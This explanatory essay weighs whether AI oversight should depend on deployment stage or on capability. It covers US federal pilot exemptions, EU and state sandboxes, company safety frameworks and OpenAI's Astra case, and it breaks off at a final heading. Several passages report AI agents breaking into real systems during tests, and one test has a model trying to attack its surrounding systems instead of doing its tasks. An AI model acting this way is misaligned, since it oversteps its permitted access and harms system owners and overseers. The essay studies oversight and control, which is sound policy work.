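# Should AI Oversight Depend on Deployment Stage or on Capability?

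## What does it mean for oversight to follow stage or capability?

AI oversight means checking what people build and do with artificial intelligence, backed by some power to require changes. Governments do part of it through law, outside evaluators do part by testing models, and AI companies do a large part themselves under their own safety policies. None of them can examine every system equally closely, so each needs a rule for how much to demand of a given developer or user. That amount is the oversight intensity.

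Oversight can follow deployment stage, meaning how far a system has moved from training towards general release. Duties are then lighter for a trial with a few hundred users than for a product on open sale. Oversight can also follow capability, meaning what a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, even if nobody uses it that way. Heavy duties then apply as soon as a model can break into computer networks, even if only its developers have access to it.

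Whether oversight follows stage or capability makes little difference for many products, because they do little harm before anyone buys them. Advanced AI models are an exception, because their developers use them internally before releasing them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the period before release at weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which was available inside the company at least six weeks before the public heard of it. In 2026, several agents (AI models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into real systems during tests. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said such failures had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

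### The ladder of stages

During training, the first stage, the developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), saving versions called checkpoints along the way. In testing, staff or outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Internal use begins when employees, or other AI systems in the company, start doing real work with it. In a limited pilot, the developer then gives a small number of outsiders access for a limited time. Developers of risky models often speak instead of "trusted access", where they pick the outsiders. At general release, anyone can use the model, either through the developer's servers or, if the weights are open, by downloading it.

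Internal deployment, the middle stage, is the least familiar. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates it from development, noting that an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value, while a tool in development is not yet operational. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses different terms, defined in *Article 3*. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use.

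Real projects don't move neatly through these stages. Testing continues after employees have started using a model, and a company can keep retraining an internal system without ever producing a version that counts as a release. Going back a stage also doesn't always remove the risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a developer can end misuse by customers by withdrawing public access, and misuse by employees by stopping internal use. But a thief can steal weights for as long as they exist, so halting training does not remove the danger it created.

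### The instruments of oversight

Oversight ranges from asking for information to ordering a stop. Disclosure interferes least, because the developer only reports what its model can do and what has gone wrong with it. A testing duty requires the developer to measure specified dangers or let others measure them. Under an approval rule, the developer needs someone's consent before moving to the next stage. Monitoring tracks the system while it runs, and containment restricts the tools, data and networks it can reach. A halt stops release, internal use or training.

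Proposals usually combine several of these. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would have leading developers publish test results and regular risk reports, hire an independent evaluator and secure their whole development environment. It would also give government the power to block or deter a dangerous deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to produce a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Government could block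 internal training as well as commercial release, so the strongest form of oversight would apply from the earliest stage.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues for them on the ground that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before deployment, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. A compulsory wait is a cruder tool. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes letting a company use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it files the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

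Companies also commit to halts in their own written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* separates commitments to stop deploying a model from commitments to stop developing one. Both apply if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Of the twelve policies METR compared in 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

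Each of these instruments can be tied to either trigger. For example, a legislature can require disclosure or a halt either at general release or at a capability threshold.

### Two things called a sandbox

The word "sandbox" causes a good deal of confusion here, because lawyers and engineers use it for different things.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement. The AI Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), defines it as a controlled framework, set up by a competent authority, in which a provider can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. Some sandboxes relax rules for participants, and others mainly offer advice. The definition allows testing "in real-world conditions", so a system in a regulatory sandbox may handle real people's cases over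 an ordinary internet connection.

An engineer's sandbox is a test environment meant to be cut off from everything else so that a model's actions have no effect outside it. It may involve no regulator. Someone who hears that a model is "in a sandbox" therefore cannot tell whether a regulator is supervising it or whether it can reach the internet, the two facts that matter most for oversight.

### What stage and capability stand for

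Neither stage nor capability is what anyone ultimately cares about. Both are proxies for harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a system that people use many times, a simple version is:

**expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful action per use × damage per harmful action**

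Deployment stage is a proxy for the number of uses, and so for how many people are exposed. This proxy works well for ordinary goods, such as METR's examples of crash tests for cars, choking-hazard tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main danger is to the consumer and a check before sale is early enough. Kwon and Casper trace current AI rules to the same tradition, with its assumptions that risk comes from external use and that duties begin at market entry. Stage is also a practical trigger for oversight because users, researchers and journalists all notice a public release, while a regulator has no independent way of learning which systems a company runs internally.

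Capability is a proxy for the damage one action could do. It also affects whether the system can extend its own reach, for instance by obtaining passwords to other systems. When that happens, the number of uses no longer measures exposure, because one use can lead to many harmful actions.

Access and safeguards can change the last two terms of the formula without changing stage or capability. Access is the set of tools, credentials, data and connections given to the system. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, points out that whether a model's tendency to misbehave becomes a harmful action depends on the tools available to it. Safeguards are the measures that block or detect such actions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence on companies' internal agents in a similar way, into means (what harm an agent could do), motive (whether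 it might try) and opportunity (whether it would succeed, given the safeguards).

This is awkward for stage-based rules because AI systems often have broader access and weaker safeguards at earlier stages. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can receive permissions no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Stix and colleagues were more tentative in 2025. They found no public evidence of what access internal systems had, but argued that companies have less incentive to safeguard them, because safeguards reduce performance and a company's reputation depends less on a system that outsiders never see.

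*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the formula. It multiplies the yearly number of attack attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scales the result by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for open weights. With the paper's numbers, the same model can be unacceptable for public release but perhaps acceptable under strong internal-only controls. This is about as good a quantitative case for oversight by stage as anyone has made, although the scaling factors are illustrative values chosen for the paper. The formula also covers only misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with the model's help. Keeping a model in-house keeps most such people from using it, but offers much less protection against a model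 that goes wrong by itself.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) base their risk measure on an agent's own actions. They adapt the method banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or systems within reach. If each step of a task has a probability *h* of a harmful action, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Severity is lower when somebody is more likely to detect the damage in time and be able to repair it.

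They warn mainly against multiplying averages. In an illustrative simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack simultaneously raised *h* from 0.4% to 18%, cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. The rise in *h* increased the chance of at least one harmful action over the twelve simulated steps from about 5% to about 91%. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks hit only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The simple formula therefore helps show which factor a rule acts on, but it estimates the worst cases poorly.

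### Two invented cases

The two cases below and their numbers are made up. In the first, a welfare office pilots a system with 200 claimants to score their benefit claims. The system can only recommend a score. A wrong score delays a claimant's payment, and the office can correct it on appeal. In the second, a developer tests an agent that can attack networks, running it 200 times in an isolated environment. The isolation is imperfect, and in each run there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent gets into a real company's systems.

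| | Benefits-scoring pilot | Network agent under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of uses | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of a harmful action per use | 5% | 0.1% |
| Damage per harmful action | $1,500 | $20 million |
| Expected harm | $15,000 | $4 million |
| Harm if every use goes wrong | $300,000 | $4 billion |

The pilot's small scale protects the claimants. Even if the system scores every one of them wrongly, the damage is limited to $300,000, and the office learns of the fault before expanding the system's use. With two million claimants, the same system would have an expected harm of $150 million. Its capability is identical in the pilot and in the national programme, so a rule based only on capability would treat both the same.

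Running the network agent only 200 times gives little protection. Cutting the tests to 20 runs would reduce expected harm to $400,000, which is still more than the pilot's worst case, and a single bad run would still cost $20 million. The runs are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand average comes from a 2% chance that somebody has misconfigured the whole environment, in which case each run has a 5% chance of doing harm. Expected harm over 200 runs is still $4 million, but about 98 batches in 100 would pass without incident, and a misconfigured batch would produce around ten break-ins. A developer could run many clean batches and wrongly conclude that the set-up was sound.

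Small scale can also be enough to keep the network agent's expected harm low, if the isolation is good. If the chance of escape is reduced to one in a million per run, expected harm falls to $4,000, less than that of the benefits pilot. This reduction comes entirely from access and safeguards, since stage and capability are unchanged.

### When the two disagree

On either view, a weak system in a small trial needs little oversight and a very capable model on general release needs a lot. The views differ on weak systems that millions of people use and on very capable models that hardly anyone can use yet.

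The second of these is now routine at the leading developers. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that for an AI capable of seizing control, a check at public release would probably come too late. It adds that delaying release also has a drawback, since a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand what is coming and react to it.

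The question is which proxy should determine how much oversight a system gets when its deployment stage calls for light scrutiny and its capability calls for heavy scrutiny, or vice versa.

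## Which rules ease scrutiny for pilots, regulatory sandboxes and trials, and why?

One of the plainest exemptions by stage covers the US government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to take certain precautions with "high-impact" AI but exempts pilots from them.

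### What the federal exemption covers

AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, access to housing, credit and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing. The hypothetical benefits-scoring pilot described earlier would probably count if staff relied mainly on the score.

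The agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before deployment, it tests the system and completes an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency monitors it for adverse effects, trains its operators, and keeps suitable human oversight. When appropriate, people affected by a decision get a human review and a chance to appeal. The agency also takes feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet them.

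A pilot is exempt from the seven practices on four conditions:

- The programme is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

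The first two conditions are firm, although OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. The agency has a lot of discretion over the other two, because it can run the pilot without an opt-out or an appeal if it judges that offering one is impossible or impracticable.

The pilot exemption is also easier to get than a waiver. To waive even one practice for a deployed system, a chief AI officer must make a written determination based on a risk assessment of that system, renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A pilot certification can lift several practices at once and needs only central tracking inside the agency.

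The Biden administration's March 2024 version, M-24-10, did not exempt pilots. According to the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, agencies could skip the minimum practices only when evaluating a product solely to decide whether to buy it, or when using the AI solely to bring it into compliance, for example by testing it under controlled conditions. The memorandum encouraged pilots as the final stage of testing before a wider release, "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards in place". A pilot was therefore one way to meet the testing requirement, but since 2025 it has been a ground for exemption from that requirement.

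### How agencies have used it

OMB does not require agencies to publish their pilot certifications, so the evidence on how agencies use the exemption is indirect. Most of it comes from their annual inventories of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list pilots too, but they have to answer questions on topics including testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

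AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, of which 440 were pilots, 1,479 were in pre-deployment, 1,040 were deployed and 314 were retired. The rest gave no stage. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact and left the safeguard questions blank for about 71% of them, but that share includes pilots and pre-deployment uses, which did not have to answer. This exemption explains only part of the missing information, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed also lacked some of what was required.

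As the April 2026 deadline arrived, the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which exempted them from the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. AI Analytics counts 215 high-impact uses for the department in the 2025 inventory, so more than half were apparently at some other stage. The State Department retired a high-impact use that it had listed as a pilot a few months earlier.

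I would not read these moves as evasion without knowing more about the systems.

A tool that has really gone back to pre-deployment no longer affects any veteran's care, which is what the rule is meant to achieve when safeguards are missing. The weakness is that the agency chooses the label that determines whether the safeguards apply.

The "high-impact" label raises the same problem, and agencies seem to have relied on it more. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Agencies across the government decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler,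 who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, adds that the test is hard to apply when the AI only informs a human. M-24-10 also told agencies to look at whether an output served as a principal basis for a decision, so the test was not wholly new.

Formal waivers are rare, but the Department of Energy has one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) promises a standard waiver procedure but describes no procedure for certifying pilots. HHS plans to apply risk management practices to high-impact uses "as they mature" beyond the pilot stage.

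### European sandboxes and real-world tests

The EU's AI Act lets developers try out a system before it meets all the requirements for sale, either in a regulatory sandbox (Article 57) or through real-world testing outside one (Article 60). The Act exempts most research and testing before release, but not real-world testing, so a developer who wants to try a high-risk system on the public needs one of these routes.

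A sandbox mainly offers advice and protection from fines. Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Participants remain liable for damage they cause to third parties. Supervisors also keep their powers. Paragraph 11, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and lets authorities suspend testing, temporarily or permanently, if no effective mitigation is possible.

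Article 60 has stricter conditions because nobody supervises the project as closely. The developer submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent under Article 61 and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people concerned. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The developer has to report serious incidents and is liable for damage.

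These conditions are much more specific than OMB's. They set a numerical time limit, require consent by default, and make reversibility a condition of running the test.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the Act, which led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The Act already allowed real-world testing outside sandboxes for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and the regulation also allows it for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Member states may allow testing for a further group of products covered by separate sectoral laws, including vehicles and aircraft, through national frameworks that they notify to the Commission. A single plan now covers both a sandbox project and any real-world testing it includes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI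 Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* (2026), three of the new testing and sandbox provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's own AI regulator, run a sandbox for the whole Union. Under the new wording, the office "may" set one up (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The Commission spoke of 2028 for this sandbox when it proposed the amendment. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that the provisional deal of May 2026 also gave each member state until 2 August 2027 to establish a national sandbox, a year longer than before. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems too (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so for now there are fewer duties from which a sandbox could give relief.

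### State schemes and Utah's prescribing pilot

US states have gone further than the EU by letting their sandboxes suspend other laws. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration that state law would otherwise require. During that time, the attorney general cannot prosecute it for breaking a law that the programme has waived. The Act's own prohibitions still apply, and participants send the state quarterly reports. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead negotiates an agreement with each company on which rules the state will relax, which safeguards the company will use, and what limits apply to the number and type of users.

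Similar national schemes have been proposed. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. In October 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", where firms could test products under temporarily modified regulations.

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 shows that relief from a rule need not mean less scrutiny. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how Nolla Health's AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose.

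Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

Utah's sequence reverses that of M-25-21, which applies light scrutiny to pilots and the full set of practices to deployed systems. Utah's approach makes sense if the main problem at the start is that nobody knows the system's error rate. Checking 100 prescriptions takes little work. As evidence builds up, each further check adds less information, and checking everything takes more work in total.

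If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in a thousand has roughly a 60% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The schedule is therefore good at catching common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. That is probably tolerable for topical acne treatments, since the short list of treatments limits how bad a rare mistake can be, but it would be much harder to justify for an AI that could prescribe anything.

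### Do the conditions fit the reasons?

Supporters of lighter early scrutiny usually combine some of four arguments: a trial exposes few people, its mistakes can be undone, regulators learn from it before they finalize the rules, and full compliance costs too much for small firms. Each argument is reasonable, but it justifies a rule only if the rule's conditions make it true.

The rules differ in how they limit exposure. Utah's agreements limit the number of users, and its prescribing pilot ties each reduction in scrutiny to a number of patients. Article 60 limits time but sets no maximum number of people. OMB asks for "limited scale" without defining it, and scale can be misleading when the people using a system are not the people it affects. FedScoop describes Mobile Fortify, a deployed app that immigration and other homeland security agents use to photograph people and look for a biometric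 match in a database. A trial of a similar tool by ten agents would have few users, but it could affect anyone they chose to photograph, and few of those people could realistically opt out.

The EU has the strongest rule on reversibility because it allows a real-world test only if the outputs can be reversed or disregarded. M-25-21 has no such condition for pilots. Appeals are the obvious way to reverse a wrong decision on benefits, but a pilot needs to offer them only where practicable. An agency relying on the federal exemption could therefore run the hypothetical benefits pilot without the appeals that made its errors tolerable.

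Even the EU's condition fits agents less well, because it covers outputs such as predictions and decisions, which an official can set aside. An agent takes actions that nobody can disregard, such as deleting a database or breaking into a computer. The consent requirement in Article 61 has a similar gap, because it protects the people taking part in a test but not the owner of a computer that an agent wrongly enters.

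The argument for easing scrutiny of pilots so that people can learn from them is stronger in principle than in federal practice. A pilot can reveal problems that no laboratory test would, and demanding proof of real-world performance while forbidding real-world trials would make no sense. But someone has to record the results. EU authorities write an exit report on each sandbox project, and Texas collects quarterly reports. In the federal system, M-25-21's pilot exemption carries no reporting duty of its own, and OMB's inventory does not require safeguard information from pilots. The public therefore learns least about high-impact uses during the pilot stage, even though that is when they are least understood.

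Cost is a real concern in Europe, where the Act's duties fall on companies of all sizes. Small firms can join national sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs, and the 2026 amendment gives them and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" priority in any sandbox the AI Office sets up. The cost argument hardly applies to M-25-21, which exempts pilots at large departments and small agencies on the same terms. Brookings found that large agencies accounted for 76% of reported uses in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists worries that agencies with less money will struggle to build their own safeguards, but it sees the result as uneven protection for the public, which an exemption would not fix. A firm's size is also a poor guide to danger, now that a start-up can build an agent on a leading developer's model.

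### Is there a ceiling on capability or access?

None of these rules sets a capability level above which the relief stops. M-25-21 sorts AI by what an agency uses its output for. Model capability is one item in the impact assessment, which a pilot has to complete only where practicable. A chief AI officer could certify a pilot of a model with strong hacking abilities under the same four conditions as a pilot of a simple scoring tool.

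OMB's reporting guidance lists common commercial uses of AI that agencies can report collectively rather than individually. The list includes scheduling meetings and summarising reports, but also generating code and managing security controls for information systems. These are ordinary office tasks when a weak model does them, but they could involve giving a strong agent wide access to an agency's computers. Even then, agencies need to report the use individually only if it is high-impact.

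M-25-21's pilot exemption leaves in place one separate check on access, the federal requirement for an "authorization to operate", which is a security approval for information systems. How well that approval limits an agent depends on whether the officials granting it consider what the agent might do with its permissions, as well as what an outside attacker might do to the system.

The EU comes closer to limiting access in Article 59, which lets sandbox participants reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest. They must keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected environment open only to authorised people. But this rule is meant to stop personal data from getting out, and it applies only to projects that use this permission. Otherwise, the authority and the developer set the limits in the sandbox plan. Those limits matter more with the new AI Office sandbox, which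 would cover systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group develops both. These can include products of the leading AI developers. The office could refuse a plan that gave an agent too much access, or suspend the test later, but suspension helps only if a supervisor notices the danger before the agent does the damage.

Utah's acne pilot has the most concrete limit. The system can only pick from a short list of creams and gels, however capable the underlying model is, and adding a more dangerous drug would require changing the pilot's terms.

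## How do capability thresholds decide how much scrutiny a model gets?

The leading AI developers have set themselves capability thresholds, which the rules for pilots and sandboxes lack. Their safety policies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, and a model with any of those abilities needs extra safeguards, however few people use it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, calls such promises "if-then commitments". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt such policies.

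### From a feared ability to a safeguard

A developer begins by naming an ability and the harm it could lead to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the largest developers, gives the example of a model that helps people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The next step is to write a threshold that testers can work with. OpenAI has two levels for hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. Words like "many" and "well-defended" leave a good deal to judgement.

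Developers then test the model, always on stand-ins for the real task, because it would be too dangerous to let a model attack, say, a real power grid. For hacking, they use benchmarks and assessments by security experts. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps, with and without the model, to measure how much it raises their success rate. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or only that the testers gave it poor tools and instructions. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison dealt with how to draw out a model's full ability.

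Finally, someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

A capability threshold determines which models need safeguards, but a policy must also specify when those safeguards have to be ready. This could be before release, before employees start using the model, or before training continues. Rules that seem to depend on capability alone therefore also depend on deployment stage, and the three best-known policies handle this differently.

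### When the three company policies apply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* draws the clearest line. A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The extra requirement makes sense because a Critical model could do severe damage from inside the company, while a High model is dangerous mostly in the hands of customers. The current version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that time, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use. It also objected that the framework commits OpenAI to little, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

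Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels". The name is easily confused with OpenAI's Critical level, but these levels correspond roughly to both High and Critical, because they mark where a model first needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that the risk is manageable, before releasing the model. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use, but only for its AI research and development levels, where a model could speed up work on its successors. For the misuse levels, the safety case is still mainly a condition of release.

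In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a stricter security standard and, in some domains, "Tracked Capability Levels". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts both as improvements but finds the new governance section thin. The company still judges itself, with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This was a strong rule because it covered training as well as release. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version in its February 2026 rewrite, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* analyses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, opens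 with recommendations for the whole industry and puts its commitments relating to competitors in an appendix.

Anthropic's main instrument is now the Risk Report, a long published argument about how dangerous its models are, which outsiders review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models and describes a review done before a model is used internally. It also argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. If that is right, checking models only at release misses most of this risk.

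The thresholds remain in Anthropic's policy, and the August report revised two of them, one on automated AI research and the other on new biological and chemical weapons. In November the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Critics at the Future of Life Institute responded by attacking what they see as a race towards AI that can build its own successors.

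| | During training or internal use | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Critical models need adequate safeguards | High and Critical models need adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests and some mitigations; a safety case for large-scale internal use at the AI research levels | A safety case for models that reach a Critical Capability Level |
| Anthropic | A review before internal use; Risk Reports that cover some unreleased models | Risk Reports, with outside review |

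OpenAI's rule is the easiest of the three to check against events, because in 2026 a model reached the capability level that is supposed to affect scrutiny during development.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, before it had finished testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and notes that OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to biology in 2025.

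The finding changed how OpenAI handled the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its new monitoring system already had to cover reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was using tools. From 7 August, any use of Astra with tools also had to be monitored. OpenAI also applied its strictest isolation rules to work involving Astra. A "significant number" of jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they did not meet the new standard.

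The threshold's role in the wider pause is less clear. Agents that OpenAI was testing had recently broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. Astra was not involved, but the pause covered some of its training. The company then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls and delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pause would have lasted if the capability finding had been the only reason.

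On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Even a simple-sounding threshold takes a lot of work to apply. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. Experts separately watched it break through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

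The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Under its table of thresholds, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI followed this rule depends on when the duty to halt begins, which the framework leaves to OpenAI to decide. If it begins with the formal rating, it never took effect, because the new requirements were in place by the time OpenAI restarted the large run, four days before it announced the rating. But OpenAI did not halt everything, and the smaller training runs in August are hard to reconcile with a duty that begins as soon as the company can no longer rule out the Critical level.

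Deciding that safeguards were sufficient for release was also a judgement call. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get round its training, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the filters and monitors to catch. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

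OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that the company had tightened isolation and encrypted checkpoints during internal development. So the Critical rating led to a staged release rather than a ban, and deployment stage became one of the safeguards under the capability rule.

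A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said this supported the rating. The models' safeguards were off in these tests, and nobody was defending the network. OpenAI's detailed account of pauses and restarts is about the first Astra. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was presenting containment during research and close monitoring during internal use as standing practice.

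Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that models are reaching its critical thresholds.

### The first tests come before anyone knows the result

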